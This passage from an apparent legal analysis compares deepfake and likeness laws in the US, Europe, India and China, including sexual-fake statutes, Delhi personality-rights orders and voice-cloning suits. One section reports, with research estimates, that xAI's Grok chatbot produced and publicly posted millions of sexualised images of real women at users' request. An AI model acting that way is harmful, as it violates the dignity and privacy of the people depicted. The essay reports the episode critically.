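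It is less clear whether the police will do as much for a single victim. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarises a July report in which the newsletter Court Watch described three successful prosecutions of men who had each targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the Act would do as much about former boyfriends, classmates and colleagues who make a few images of one person. Experts interviewed for Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) also warned that these cases are becoming harder to prosecute.

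### The DEFIANCE Act

A 2022 federal law lets victims themselves sue over intimate images shared without their consent, but courts have not settled whether it covers fakes. The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill that the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would extend the law to "intimate digital forgeries", expressly including those with a label or disclosure. According to the bill's findings, telling viewers that an image is fake does not reduce the harm.

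The bill would reach more people than the Take It Down Act does. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly shared a fake, made or kept it in order to share it, or asked for it and received it. They could also sue someone who made a fake and showed it to nobody, if the maker knew or recklessly ignored that the victim had not consented and would probably be harmed.

A successful claimant could choose fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The lower sum is thirty times the minimum that an individual would owe for a fake under the NO FAKES Act. Claimants could instead recover their actual losses and the defendant's profits. They could also ask for legal fees and an order to destroy the image. Courts could let them sue under a pseudonym, which matters to someone who doesn't want the case to draw more viewers to the image. They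 would have ten years to sue after discovering the fake, or after turning 18 if that came later.

Section 230 would probably protect platforms from most of these claims, because the bill does not create an intellectual property right. A victim who could not identify the maker would still depend on the removal duty.

The House has not voted on the bill. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported that Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual fakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote. In early December, Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks the positions of members of Congress, still listed the bill as waiting in the House. Like the NO FAKES Act, it will lapse if the present Congress ends without passing it.

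States could also act. The Uniform Law Commission, which writes model statutes for state legislatures, has been drafting one on sexual deepfakes, but it would apply only in states that adopt it.

### Offences in Britain, France and Italy

In England and Wales, sharing an intimate image without consent has been an offence since January 2024, even if the image only appears to be a photograph. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the sharer meant to cause distress, though a sharer who did can receive a longer sentence. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The government brought those offences into force in early 2026.

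The European Commission's IP Helpdesk notes that France and Italy have also created new offences. France's 2024 law on sexual fakes covers a person's words as well as their image, and applies even to someone who shows the fake to only one other person. Italy's 2025 law covers non-sexual material too. It punishes anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading AI-altered images, videos or voices that could mislead people about whether they are genuine. Italian prosecutors normally cannot act until the victim files a complaint.

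| Law | Covers making alone? | Covers voices? | Effect of a clear AI label | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | No | No | Uncertain | 2 years in prison for a fake of an adult |
| US DEFIANCE Act (bill) | Yes, if harm was likely | No | None | $150,000 or $250,000 in fixed damages |
| England and Wales | Yes | No | Probably none | 2 years in prison for the most serious sharing offences |
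| France, sexual fakes | No | Yes | None | 3 years in prison if published online |
| Italy, harmful fakes | No | Yes | Probably a defence | 5 years in prison |

In addition to these national offences, the EU's AI Act has since 2 August 2026 required people and companies that use AI professionally to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Satirists and artists may make the disclosure in a way that does not spoil the work.

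### Are narrow laws safer for speech?

Courts have so far upheld most criminal laws against sharing intimate images. The Congressional Research Service counts six state supreme courts that have rejected free-speech challenges to them, most after applying the strictest constitutional test. The judges relied on features that the federal offences share, such as requiring that the defendant act knowingly and exempting matters of public concern.

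The removal duty has no such record. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that sexual images shared without consent cause serious harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Someone who dislikes a lawful image can demand its removal, and the platform has two days to decide and little reason to refuse. The criticism is persuasive because Congress included neither a counter-notice nor a penalty for false requests, both of which the NO FAKES Act would provide. A counter-notice that restored an image during a dispute would be much worse for the victim of a sexual fake than for someone imitated in a song, but Congress could have penalised false requests without requiring platforms to restore disputed images.

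A Minnesota law that bans "nudification" technology itself has met similar objections, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, condemns the apps and has no sympathy for Musk, but thinks the ban is far too broad and probably unconstitutional. A law aimed at one harm can still restrict a good deal of lawful speech if it defines the banned tool loosely.

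### What these laws add and leave out

The main advantage of criminal law is that the state investigates and prosecutes at its own expense, not the victim's. Police can get warrants to identify an anonymous account and search phones, and they can ask foreign forces for help. The threat of prison may also deter someone with no savings, who has little to fear from a damages award. A likeness right only lets its owner sue and perhaps send a takedown notice. However, victims who rely on the police lose control of the case, because prosecutors may decide that it is too small to pursue.

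Neither the DEFIANCE Act nor the Take It Down Act covers fake sexual audio, or non-sexual fakes such as a realistic video of a teacher shouting racist abuse at pupils. The teacher could sue for defamation if the video is not labelled as fake, but may otherwise have to rely on the emotional distress claim. The federal definition also requires nudity or explicit conduct, so it does not cover some sexualised pictures, such as those that users of xAI's chatbot Grok have made of real people in bathing suits.

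Legislators can fill each gap with another statute, as American states are doing. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 guide by the law firm Wiley, describes a growing number of state laws on AI impersonation and a separate set on election messages. Supporters of narrow laws can argue that legislators have to show that a harm is real each time they pass a new statute. But victims have to wait for that statute, and the result is the patchwork of state laws that the sponsors of the NO FAKES Act want to replace.

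### The three test cases under harm-specific laws

**Case A.** These laws suit this case best. The victim can ask the platform to remove the image within 48 hours, if the duty covers fakes, and can report the account to the police without knowing who runs it. An American prosecutor would have to rebut the argument that the caption makes the image distinguishable from a real one. The DEFIANCE Act would remove that argument from a civil suit and offer the victim at least $150,000. In England both the maker and the sharer have committed an offence, and in France the sharer has. The caption might protect the account holder in Italy, where the fake must be capable of misleading people. Defamation and false light would probably fail for the same reason, so the victim's best tort claim would be emotional distress.

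In Case B, the actor gets almost nothing in the United States. The advert is not sexual, and an ordinary commercial does not harm a narrator's reputation or portray them in a highly offensive way. Customers have no fraud claim if the product is as described. In Italy, the actor might complain to prosecutors, because the law there covers deceptive voices and the lost fee could count as unjust harm. However, a prison sentence seems out of proportion to an unpaid voice job. The EU's labelling duty would require the company to disclose the clone, but not to pay the actor.

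**Case C.** The satirist is safer under these laws than under any of the broader rights. As a public official, the minister would have to prove actual malice in an American defamation suit, and under *Falwell* could not avoid that requirement by suing for emotional distress instead. Intimate-image law does not apply. The satirist's intentions would matter most, and a message to a friend hoping that viewers "fall for it" would be strong evidence of actual malice. Italy is riskier because its offence covers deceptive fakes of any kind and has no express exception for satire, and because prosecutors can act without a complaint when the target is a public authority attacked over its official functions.

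## What courts have ordered in likeness cases

Judges have now decided enough cases to check some of the predictions that supporters of each kind of law make about what victims could win in court. Indian judges have ordered platforms to remove fakes of more than twenty film stars, cricketers and other public figures, often within days. Nearly all of these orders are provisional and carry no damages. Courts in Berlin and Beijing have awarded voice actors modest sums after full proceedings. In the United States, a jury awarded a large sum in the 1980s over a human imitator, but the court in the leading case on cloned voices has issued only a preliminary ruling.

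### How a Delhi order against unknown people works

No Indian statute creates a general right in one's face or voice. Judges have built one from the constitutional right to privacy and older claims such as passing off, defamation and copyright. Verma (2026) writes in *Borrowed Clothes* that in almost any week of 2026 a film star, cricketer or television personality was asking the Delhi High Court to enforce it.

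In India, a claimant who does not know who made a fake can sue an unknown defendant under a placeholder name, usually Ashok Kumar, the local equivalent of John Doe. The Delhi High Court first allowed this in 2002, in a case brought by a broadcaster to stop unknown cable operators from pirating the football World Cup. The claimant normally also sues the accounts and sellers they have found, the platforms, and the government departments that can have websites blocked.

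The list of parties in the Delhi High Court's *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026) is typical. Sharma, a cricketer, sued nineteen defendants. Apart from Ashok Kumar, eight are social-media accounts with names such as "sdcricfact661", listed in the court papers at the Indian offices of Meta or X. Four are businesses with their own addresses. The others are Amazon, Flipkart, Meta, X and two government departments.

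The claimant then asks for an interim injunction. The judge considers whether the claimant has an arguable case, whether they would suffer harm that money could not repair later, and whether refusing the order would hurt them more than granting it would hurt the defendants. Defendants are normally entitled to notice of the application, but the procedural rules let a judge act without it if the delay would defeat the purpose of the order. A sexual fake, for example, can spread widely before the defendants are served.

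Relief can come within days. Thapliyal (2026), in *Delhi High Court To Pass Order On Actor Vijay Deverakonda's Plea*, reported that Justice Vikas Mahajan heard the actor's case briefly on 8 October and promised an order. Two days later Srivastava, in *Delhi High Court protects personality rights of actor Vijay Deverakonda*, described its terms. Meta, Google and X had to remove the posts on the actor's list. Within 72 hours of receiving the order, online shops had to take down unlicensed merchandise and domain registrars had to suspend websites that impersonated him. The judge also told two government departments to have internet providers block those sites.

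None of this requires finding the maker, but a claimant who wants to pursue the maker can ask the court for help. In the actor Kriti Sanon's case, the court gave platforms three weeks to hand over basic subscriber information and records of the internet addresses behind the offending pages, according to Srivastava's *Delhi High Court protects personality rights of Kriti Sanon*. Any claim for damages is left until trial.

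### From Anil Kapoor to Kriti Sanon

The actor Anil Kapoor obtained the best-known early order on 20 September 2023. Without first hearing the other side, Justice Prathiba Singh barred named defendants and unknown others from commercially exploiting his name, image and voice, including with AI and face-morphing software. She also told registrars to suspend domain names that used his name. She accepted that the law protects news, satire and genuine criticism of famous people. But she said such speech becomes unlawful when it crosses a line and tarnishes the person, a test that much ordinary mockery could fail.

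In July 2024, the Bombay High Court similarly ordered several companies to stop offering voice-cloning tools that could turn a recording into the voice of the singer Arijit Singh. That order was also interim. The same court reportedly made an order for the actor Preity Zinta in July 2026, but its terms are unconfirmed.

By then such orders were routine in Delhi. On 29 May 2026 Justice Jyoti Singh protected the actor Naga Chaitanya, whose name several websites were using as a category for pornographic videos. The Pioneer's *HC protects personality rights of actor Naga Chaitanya* (2026) lists more than a dozen earlier claimants, all public figures, including a spiritual leader, a podcaster and the politician Shashi Tharoor. In July the same judge made an order for Ravi Kishan, an actor and member of parliament (Thapliyal, *Delhi High Court Protects Actor Ravi Kishan's Personality Rights*, 2026).

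The judges disagree on why these people have a right. When the former cricketer Yuvraj Singh complained of fake videos showing him attacking other players, Justice Singh held that his stature as a celebrated cricketer gave him proprietary rights over his personality. The Pioneer's *Delhi HC protects Yuvraj Singh's personality rights* (2026) quotes her as wanting to deal with violators "with a heavy hand". If the right depends on fame, an unknown victim of the same software might have a weaker claim, or none.

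Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav rejected that idea in Sanon's case on 29 October. He said the rights belong to every individual, and fame matters only in deciding whether an identity has commercial value and how much its misuse costs. He also treated "personality rights" as a label for several separate claims, including publicity, privacy, passing off and defamation, each with its own requirements and defences. Post and Rothman had urged American judges to separate these interests in much the same way. Justice Kaurav added that the right of publicity cannot simply be part of the fundamental right to privacy, because then nobody could license it and celebrity endorsements would have no legal basis.

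His approach would help the victim in Case A, whose likeness has no commercial value to protect but who has a strong complaint about privacy and dignity. Sanon's case was partly of that kind. Accounts claiming to represent her were posting sexualised AI images, and the platforms had not responded to her complaints.

### What happens after the interim order

Few of these suits seem to reach a final judgment, but one brought by the film star Amitabh Bachchan did. On 6 November 2026, Justice Kaurav of the Delhi High Court decided it in his favour and barred the defendants from using his name, image and voice commercially without permission (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Decrees Amitabh Bachchan's Personality Rights Suit Against Multiple Defendants*). Bachchan had obtained an interim order in November 2022, so if both rulings came in the same suit, it took almost four years.

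Most claimants have little reason to go to trial, because the interim order already removes the material they complained about, and a trial would cost more and might go badly. After the actor Vivek Oberoi obtained his interim order, he appeared to the court to be avoiding any further part in the case. Thyagarajan reports in *Vivek Oberoi evading proceedings after securing interim order in personality rights case* that Oberoi's lawyer told the court he was receiving no instructions. The court released the lawyer and appointed someone else to make sure Oberoi's side was represented.

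Defendants have even less reason to fight. Someone who runs a cricket gossip page anonymously would have to reveal their identity and pay a lawyer to keep a few posts online.

At a hearing in Abhishek Sharma's personality rights suit on 7 July 2026, the judge considered an AI-altered picture of Sharma with his manager and said the line between defamation and personality rights was thin and "in a flux". *Delhi HC on Abhishek Sharma's Personality Rights Suit* (2026) also reports that Meta's lawyer warned against extending the claim to everything unfavourable about a person, because platforms would then have to "clean up the internet".

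Two days later the judge agreed to order the removal of the links Sharma had identified. Several posts had already come down after he complained to the platforms. Prokerala's *Delhi HC to pass interim order protecting cricketer Abhishek Sharma's personality rights* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to remove two more and that Amazon was willing to take down merchandise if the court ordered it. The judge would not yet restrain defendants Sharma had just added to the case. Srivastava's *Delhi High Court issues summons in Abhishek Sharma's personality rights suit* reports that Sharma had to serve them with the summons first.

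The next decision came on 23 November. Lawyers appeared for the government, Flipkart, Meta and one of the sellers, but apparently for none of the account holders. Justice Kaurav, who now had the case, identified five kinds of complaint and refused to treat them as a single claim that could justify a sweeping injunction. He apparently confirmed the July order, according to a Gujarati-language report by Akila News. Even here, the companies did most of the arguing, and a platform's main concern is its own workload, which does not always match its users' interest in speaking freely.

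### Do these suits restrain criticism?

Critics say celebrities can use likeness claims to get unflattering speech removed quickly. A claimant can list obscene fakes, unlicensed mugs, jokes and hostile commentary together, and a judge who sees the obscene fakes first may order everything removed.

The actor Janhvi Kapoor asked the Delhi High Court to order the removal of more than 5,000 pages, which allegedly included pornographic AI images, fake booking agencies and chatbots that imitated her. On 11 August 2026 Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani agreed to act against plainly pornographic material and against people who used her identity to sell things. He told her lawyers to submit a chart sorting the pages. He refused to order the removal of fan pages, which he said might be "lampooning, adulatory of your work, critical of your work". Srivastava, in *Delhi High Court directs takedown of obscene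 content on Janhvi Kapoor*, reports that Meta's lawyer called it humanly impossible to check 5,000 links.

Justice Bhambhani also refused a dynamic injunction, an order that lets a claimant add new copies or similar pages later without asking for a fresh ruling each time. Such an order would save a victim from returning to court whenever a fake reappeared, but platforms would then remove later pages that no judge had reviewed, or at least not carefully. The list stood at 6,884 web addresses when his written order became public, and *Delhi High Court Refuses Blanket Takedown Order* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that he would not order a blanket removal.

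He drew the same distinction for Alakh Pandey, the founder of the tutoring company Physics Wallah. Bhatt (2026), in *Delhi HC*, reports that Pandey won interim protection against impersonation, sexually vulgar content and people who made money from his identity without a licence. But the judge warned that people must not use personality rights to hide information about wrongdoing or stop caricature and parody. The headline of Thapliyal (2026), *Personality Rights Can't Extinguish Caricature, Lampooning Or Parody*, makes an exception for commercial exploitation. This exception could be large, since many comedians earn advertising money from their videos.

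Some defendants are easy to find and want to defend their work. The film producer Amit Jani has challenged in the Supreme Court an interim order that the actor Salman Khan won against the makers of *Kala Hiran: The Battle for Legacy*, according to Bollywood Hungama's *Kala Hiran producer Amit Jani challenges Delhi HC order* (2026). "Kala hiran" means blackbuck, the protected antelope that Khan was prosecuted for poaching, so the film apparently deals with a matter of public record. A procedure designed for anonymous pornographers is hard to justify against a named film-maker commenting on a criminal case.

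In early September, Justice Bhambhani appointed lawyers to advise the court independently in Kapoor's and Oberoi's suits. He was particularly concerned about "over-broad" requests involving defamation or satire (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Appoints Amici Curiae In Personality Rights Suit*). He then decided to hear three celebrities' suits together from 30 September to settle the scope of personality rights claims (Srivastava, *Delhi High Court to decide personality rights cases of 3 celebrities together*).

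One of the advisers, the constitutional lawyer Gautam Bhatia, argued that Indian law recognises no standalone claim for "personality rights" joined to a broad injunction against unknown people, according to *Broad 'Personality Rights' Claims Risk Free Speech* (Thapliyal, 2026). He asked the court to protect satire, memes and fan work. If the judge agrees, claimants would have to prove invasion of privacy, defamation or passing off separately, and each of those has defences that a speaker can use. The examination was still pending on 9 October, when Hasan and Sara (2026), in *When Personality Rights Become Shortcut To Restrain Speech*, asked how Indian law should distinguish a person's identity from other people's expression. Whether the court has ruled since then is unconfirmed.

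Claimants can reasonably reply that someone in Sanon's position can't wait for a trial while strangers share sexual images of her, and that a defendant who thinks an order goes too far can ask the judge to lift it. Sanon complained to the platforms before she sued, and they ignored her. Hindustan Times' *From Amitabh Bachchan to Janhvi Kapoor* (2026) also describes a shift by courts towards a more careful, narrower approach. Sanon's order exempts news, review, criticism, commentary, satire, parody, caricature and fan expression. Deverakonda could not get an immediate ban on the word "Rowdy", which he associates with one of his film roles, but the judge took a different view of people who combined the word with an AI-altered image of him.

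The reply is convincing for sexual fakes and fake endorsements, where a hasty mistake does little damage to public debate. It is weaker for the other items on a long list. An exemption for satire mostly helps people who post in future, because a platform that receives a court order listing a specific web address will probably delete that page without checking whether it is satire. The right to have an order lifted is also of little use to an anonymous critic.

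A 2023 case suggests that claimants do less well when the defendant contests the claim. In *Digital Collectibles v. Galactus Funware*, a company that held licences from several cricketers tried to stop a rival from selling digital trading cards with players' names and drawings of them. The rival had good lawyers, and the Delhi High Court refused an interim injunction. It held that the right of publicity does not prevent people from using information that is already public, or from using celebrities' names and images in satire, art and news. The cards were not deepfakes, but the reasoning would apply to many items on the lists that judges have since approved without hearing an opponent.

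### The American voice cases

American claimants have usually sued an identified company for money. Bette Midler sued over a Ford commercial. The advertising agency Young & Rubicam had asked her to sing in it, and her manager had refused. The agency then hired one of her former backing singers, Ula Hedwig, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. People who knew Midler thought they were hearing her. The trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief", but found no law against it.

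The federal appeals court disagreed in 1988, holding that an advertiser commits a wrong under California's common law if it deliberately imitates the distinctive voice of a widely known professional singer to sell a product. A jury awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency in 1989. Tom Waits's suit over the Doritos advert ended in 1992 with $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. Most of the compensation was for injury to his feelings and reputation rather than for the fee he would have charged.

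These precedents help Case B less than they seem to, because the *Midler* rule covers only widely known voices. The actor in Case B is a professional with a distinctive voice, but is not widely known.

The plaintiffs in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, are working actors who did voice jobs through the freelance website Fiverr. According to their complaint, customers who turned out to be connected with Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings they said were for research, and Sage $400 for what they called test scripts for radio adverts. Lehrman later heard his voice on a podcast he had never recorded. Lovo was selling clones of the two actors' voices under invented names.

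They sued in May 2024, and Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case on 10 July 2025. At this stage, a judge assumes that the claimants' allegations are true and decides only whether the law would give them a remedy.

| Claim against Lovo | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| New York's civil rights statute on names, pictures and voices | Survived |
| Breach of contract | Survived |
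| New York consumer-protection law | Survived |
| Federal trademark law | Failed |
| Copyright in the original recordings, where Lovo used the recordings themselves | Survived in part |
| Copyright, for training the software on the recordings | Failed, but the actors could try again with more detail |
| Copyright, for the clones' new speech | Failed |

The trademark claim failed largely because the actors' voices were the service they sold rather than a mark identifying the seller. The copyright claim over the clones failed because American copyright in a recording does not cover imitations.

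The civil rights claim rests on New York's 1903 privacy statute, so the actors did not need a new property right, and they did not have to be famous. But the result depends partly on Lovo's direct dealings with the actors and its promises about how it would use the recordings. Many victims, such as people whose voices a stranger clones from a podcast, have received no such promises.

The court awarded the actors nothing in that ruling, and it is unconfirmed whether it has since decided if Lovo is liable. American victims have also sued AI developers over sexual images, but those cases depend on whether a developer is responsible for what its users make.

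### Cloned voices in Berlin and Beijing

German viewers know Manfred Lehmann's voice as that of Bruce Willis, whose films he dubs. A YouTuber used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice in two political videos that also promoted the YouTuber's online shop. On 20 August 2025, about a year after the videos appeared, the Berlin regional court ordered the YouTuber to pay €4,000.

The court relied on the general right of personality. Because the YouTuber had taken something people normally pay for, the court awarded what a licence would have cost, which it put at €2,000 per video. The YouTuber had got the voice from AI software instead of recording Lehmann, but this did not matter because viewers' comments showed that people recognised the voice as his.

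The YouTuber argued that the videos were satire. The court was not persuaded, because Lehmann was not the target of the joke and the YouTuber had used Lehmann's voice to attract viewers and customers. Viewers might also have thought that Lehmann shared the videos' politics. The satirist in Case C is in a better position because the minister is the target. However, a satirist who used a well-known narrator's voice for the same video might have to pay the narrator.

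The Beijing Internet Court reached a similar result on 23 April 2024 in a case with more defendants. A voice actor whom the court called Ms Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The media company gave the recordings to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech voice. The voice passed through two other businesses to an app operator, and Yin discovered it when clips made with the app spread online.

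The media company argued, in effect, that it could do as it liked with its own recordings. The court held that copyright in a recording does not include permission to make an AI version of the speaker's voice. It ordered the media company and the software company to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, and required an apology. The app operator and the intermediary businesses owed no damages because they were not at fault.

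Case B has the same problem, since the actor's former clients own the recordings. The Beijing court also ruled that it is enough for the public in the relevant field to recognise the voice, which helps an actor known to colleagues but not to the general public. The NO FAKES Act does not specify who must be able to recognise it.

Both awards are much smaller than Midler's. The Berlin sum is also less than the $10,000 that the NO FAKES Act would guarantee for two videos by an individual. A €4,000 judgment may not justify the trouble of suing, unless the claimant mainly wants to warn others. But Lehmann and Yin won money without owning anything they could sell, which counts against the view that only a property right gives voice actors a financial remedy.

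### What these cases cannot show

Most of the winners are famous. The law need not require fame, as Justice Kaurav said in Sanon's case, but suing is expensive. The Delhi High Court also generally hears civil suits at first instance only if they are worth more than 20 million rupees, roughly a quarter of a million dollars. A student whose classmate has made a sexual fake of them is unlikely to sue there. The orders are therefore very little evidence of how an ordinary victim would fare, and the few working actors who have won all had an identifiable company or person to sue.

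The Delhi orders are also poor evidence about who is right, because the judge has usually heard only the claimant and decided only that the claim is arguable. One contested appeal would establish a legal rule more firmly than twenty such orders, particularly when judges of the same court give different reasons for their orders.

No one can tell from the orders how many fakes remain. The 6,884 addresses on Janhvi Kapoor's list are the pages her team found and objected to, including some the judge thought lawful. Nobody appears to have counted the fakes of a claimant before and after an order, or checked how soon people uploaded the same clips again. Some pages would have disappeared without an order, as several did in Sharma's case after ordinary complaints.

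Speed is also an unreliable measure. Deverakonda's two days are counted from his hearing, not from the first fake, and they reflect Indian rules on interim relief more than the nature of his right. A German court can also issue an injunction before trial without treating a likeness as property. *Lehrman* has taken longer partly because the actors are seeking damages on behalf of a large group.

In the table, "judgment" means that the court decided the whole claim, although a party could still have appealed.

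| Claimant and court | Did the claimant identify the maker? | Legal basis | Time taken | Order or sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bette Midler, California | Yes, an advertising agency | California common law on voices | About four years from advert to verdict | $400,000 | Judgment |
| Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, New York | Yes, Lovo | New York civil rights statute, contract, consumer law | Almost 14 months to the first major ruling | None yet | Preliminary ruling |
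| Manfred Lehmann, Berlin | Yes, a YouTuber | General right of personality | About a year | €4,000 | Judgment |
| Ms Yin, Beijing | Yes, a software company | Civil Code protection of voices | Filed in 2023, decided in April 2024 | 250,000 yuan and an apology | Judgment |
| Amitabh Bachchan, Delhi | Some defendants | Personality rights | Almost four years, if it is the 2022 suit | Ban on commercial use | Judgment |
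| Anil Kapoor, Delhi | Some defendants | Publicity, privacy and related claims | Granted at the outset, September 2023 | Ban on commercial use, websites suspended | Interim |
| Abhishek Sharma, Delhi | Sellers, but mostly not the account holders | Five separate kinds of complaint | Two days between hearings in July 2026 | Listed links removed | Interim, apparently confirmed in November |
| Janhvi Kapoor, Delhi | Mostly not | Personality rights, under examination | Granted at a hearing in August 2026 | Obscene and commercial material removed, fan pages left up | Interim |
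| Vijay Deverakonda, Delhi | Some defendants | Personality rights | About two days from hearing to order | Posts removed, shops and registrars given 72 hours | Interim |
| Kriti Sanon, Delhi | Mostly not | Publicity, privacy and dignity | Filing date unconfirmed, order on 29 October 2026 | Listed pages removed, user data within three weeks | Interim |

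## Reaching anonymous makers, platforms and AI developers

The voice actors who have won in court all knew whom to sue, but people shown in fakes often do not. Supporters of a property right say it would help these people by letting them hold the platform responsible instead. This is partly true in the United States because of an exception in one federal statute, though the exception matters less against companies whose AI systems make the fakes. European law already imposes duties on platforms without treating a likeness as property.

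### What people make, and of whom

Researchers and campaigners often say that 98% of deepfakes online are pornographic. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeats this figure from earlier work. The figure predates chatbots that edit photographs for almost anyone. A current percentage would also have to include all the cloned narrators, fake endorsements and satirical clips, which nobody appears to have counted. The better recent studies each measure one website or tool.

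*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable AI models for making deepfakes, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of more than 2,000 models the researchers examined in detail, 96% targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users without large followings. Tennessee's rule on cloning tools fits a model built to copy one person, but a court would still have to identify whoever uploaded it.

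Case studies cited in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), by Cui, Wu and Zhang, suggest that makers increasingly use undressing software on people in their own social circles.

### The Grok images of January 2026

xAI's chatbot Grok is built into Elon Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, people on X began asking it to undress women in real photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly in the same conversation.

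*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this took nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, produced a higher estimate of about 3 million sexualised images by extrapolating from a sample. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days, and an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised.

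A random sample of that size should put the percentage within one point of the true value, so the main uncertainty is what the software counted as sexualised. CCDH also included men and children, which explains part of the gap between the two estimates. Neither figure is a count of victims, because one person can appear in many images and some people may have asked for pictures of themselves.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, and tightened the limits on 14 January. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed real people in images.

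The most careful figures cover the weeks after these restrictions. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. Another AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexual fakes of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. The share is 2.94% without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person shown.

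The fall from 65% to 3% does not show how well the restrictions worked. CCDH counted every sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which someone explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. They also left out 1,436 conversations whose images they could no longer retrieve, some perhaps because X had deleted them.

About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The study classed 23% as private individuals, but this figure is rough because the software assigned people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time in a check. The requests came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, averaging about 34 each. Stopping a few persistent users could prevent a good deal of abuse.

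Fontana and colleagues also explain how Grok changed the way sexual fakes are made and posted. Previously, someone had to find suitable software, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and post it somewhere. On X, a single public request replaced these steps. The law treats makers, toolmakers and hosts differently, but here the user and Musk's companies shared those roles.

Governments responded without relying on anyone's ownership of a likeness. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the online groups behind sexual fakes, also cites a report that the British regulator Ofcom was investigating X. The outcomes of both investigations are unconfirmed.

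Minnesota's ban on AI tools that digitally undress people, which xAI had sued to stop, took effect on 1 August. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that companies that break the law can be fined $500,000. Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that federal judge Donovan Frank refused to block it on 4 September, although the US Justice Department had supported xAI.

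### Anonymous makers and makers without money

In the United States, a claimant who knows only an account's name can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to make the platform disclose who runs the account. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, many courts first require evidence that the claim has merit. The platform may have only an email address and an IP address, in which case the claimant has to ask the internet provider for a name. This fails if the maker used a service that hides their IP address.

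The DMCA lets copyright owners obtain a subpoena from a court clerk without first filing a lawsuit, and the NO FAKES Act would also create a subpoena procedure for people shown in fakes. Such subpoenas are a practical advantage of the property approach, but Congress could give the same power to victims of sexual fakes without treating their faces as property.

Finding the maker does not help much if the maker has no money. A minimum award of $150,000 is worth no more than one of $5,000 if the defendant can pay neither. American bankruptcy law generally does not cancel debts for wilful and malicious injury, so a victim could wait until a student defendant starts earning. Few lawyers would take a case on those terms, so many claimants look for a company to sue.

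### Makers abroad

An American court can hear a case only if the defendant has enough connection with the place where the court sits. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that injuring someone who lives in a state is not enough by itself. Karen Hepp, a television newsreader in Philadelphia, sued Facebook, Reddit and Imgur after a photograph of her appeared on their sites without her consent, including in a dating advert. The appeals court held that the Pennsylvania court had no jurisdiction over Reddit or Imgur, according to Midpage's *Karen Hepp v. Facebook*, although both are American companies. A maker in another country may be even harder to bring before a local court.

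In the European Union, where people can sue depends partly on whether the right counts as personal or as intellectual property. In *eDate Advertising* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that someone whose personality rights are violated online can sue in the country where they have their centre of interests, usually where they live, and claim for all the harm, wherever it occurred. In *Hejduk* (2015), a case about photographs on a website, however, the court held that a copyright owner can sue in any EU country where people can view the material, but can recover only for the harm in that country. To recover for all the harm, the owner normally has to sue where the defendant lives. These rules apply to defendants based in the EU, while claims against other defendants mostly fall under national rules.

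If courts treated Denmark's section 73a as copyright because of where it appears, Danes could lose this advantage but might gain more certainty about which country's law applies. The EU's common rules on that question exclude violations of privacy and personality rights, so the answer varies between national courts. For intellectual property, courts apply the law of the country for which the owner claims protection, so a Dane would be surer of having Danish law applied to a fake made in Spain.

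A judgment also has to be enforceable where the maker lives. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts will not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost in an American court too. The Act defines defamation broadly enough to include false light. A judgment for using someone's likeness without consent may fall outside the Act, because the claimant does not have to allege that anything was false. This advantage applies to both publicity and personal image claims, so it is not a reason to prefer a property right. An American court could still refuse to enforce either kind of judgment on public policy grounds.

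### Copies that reappear

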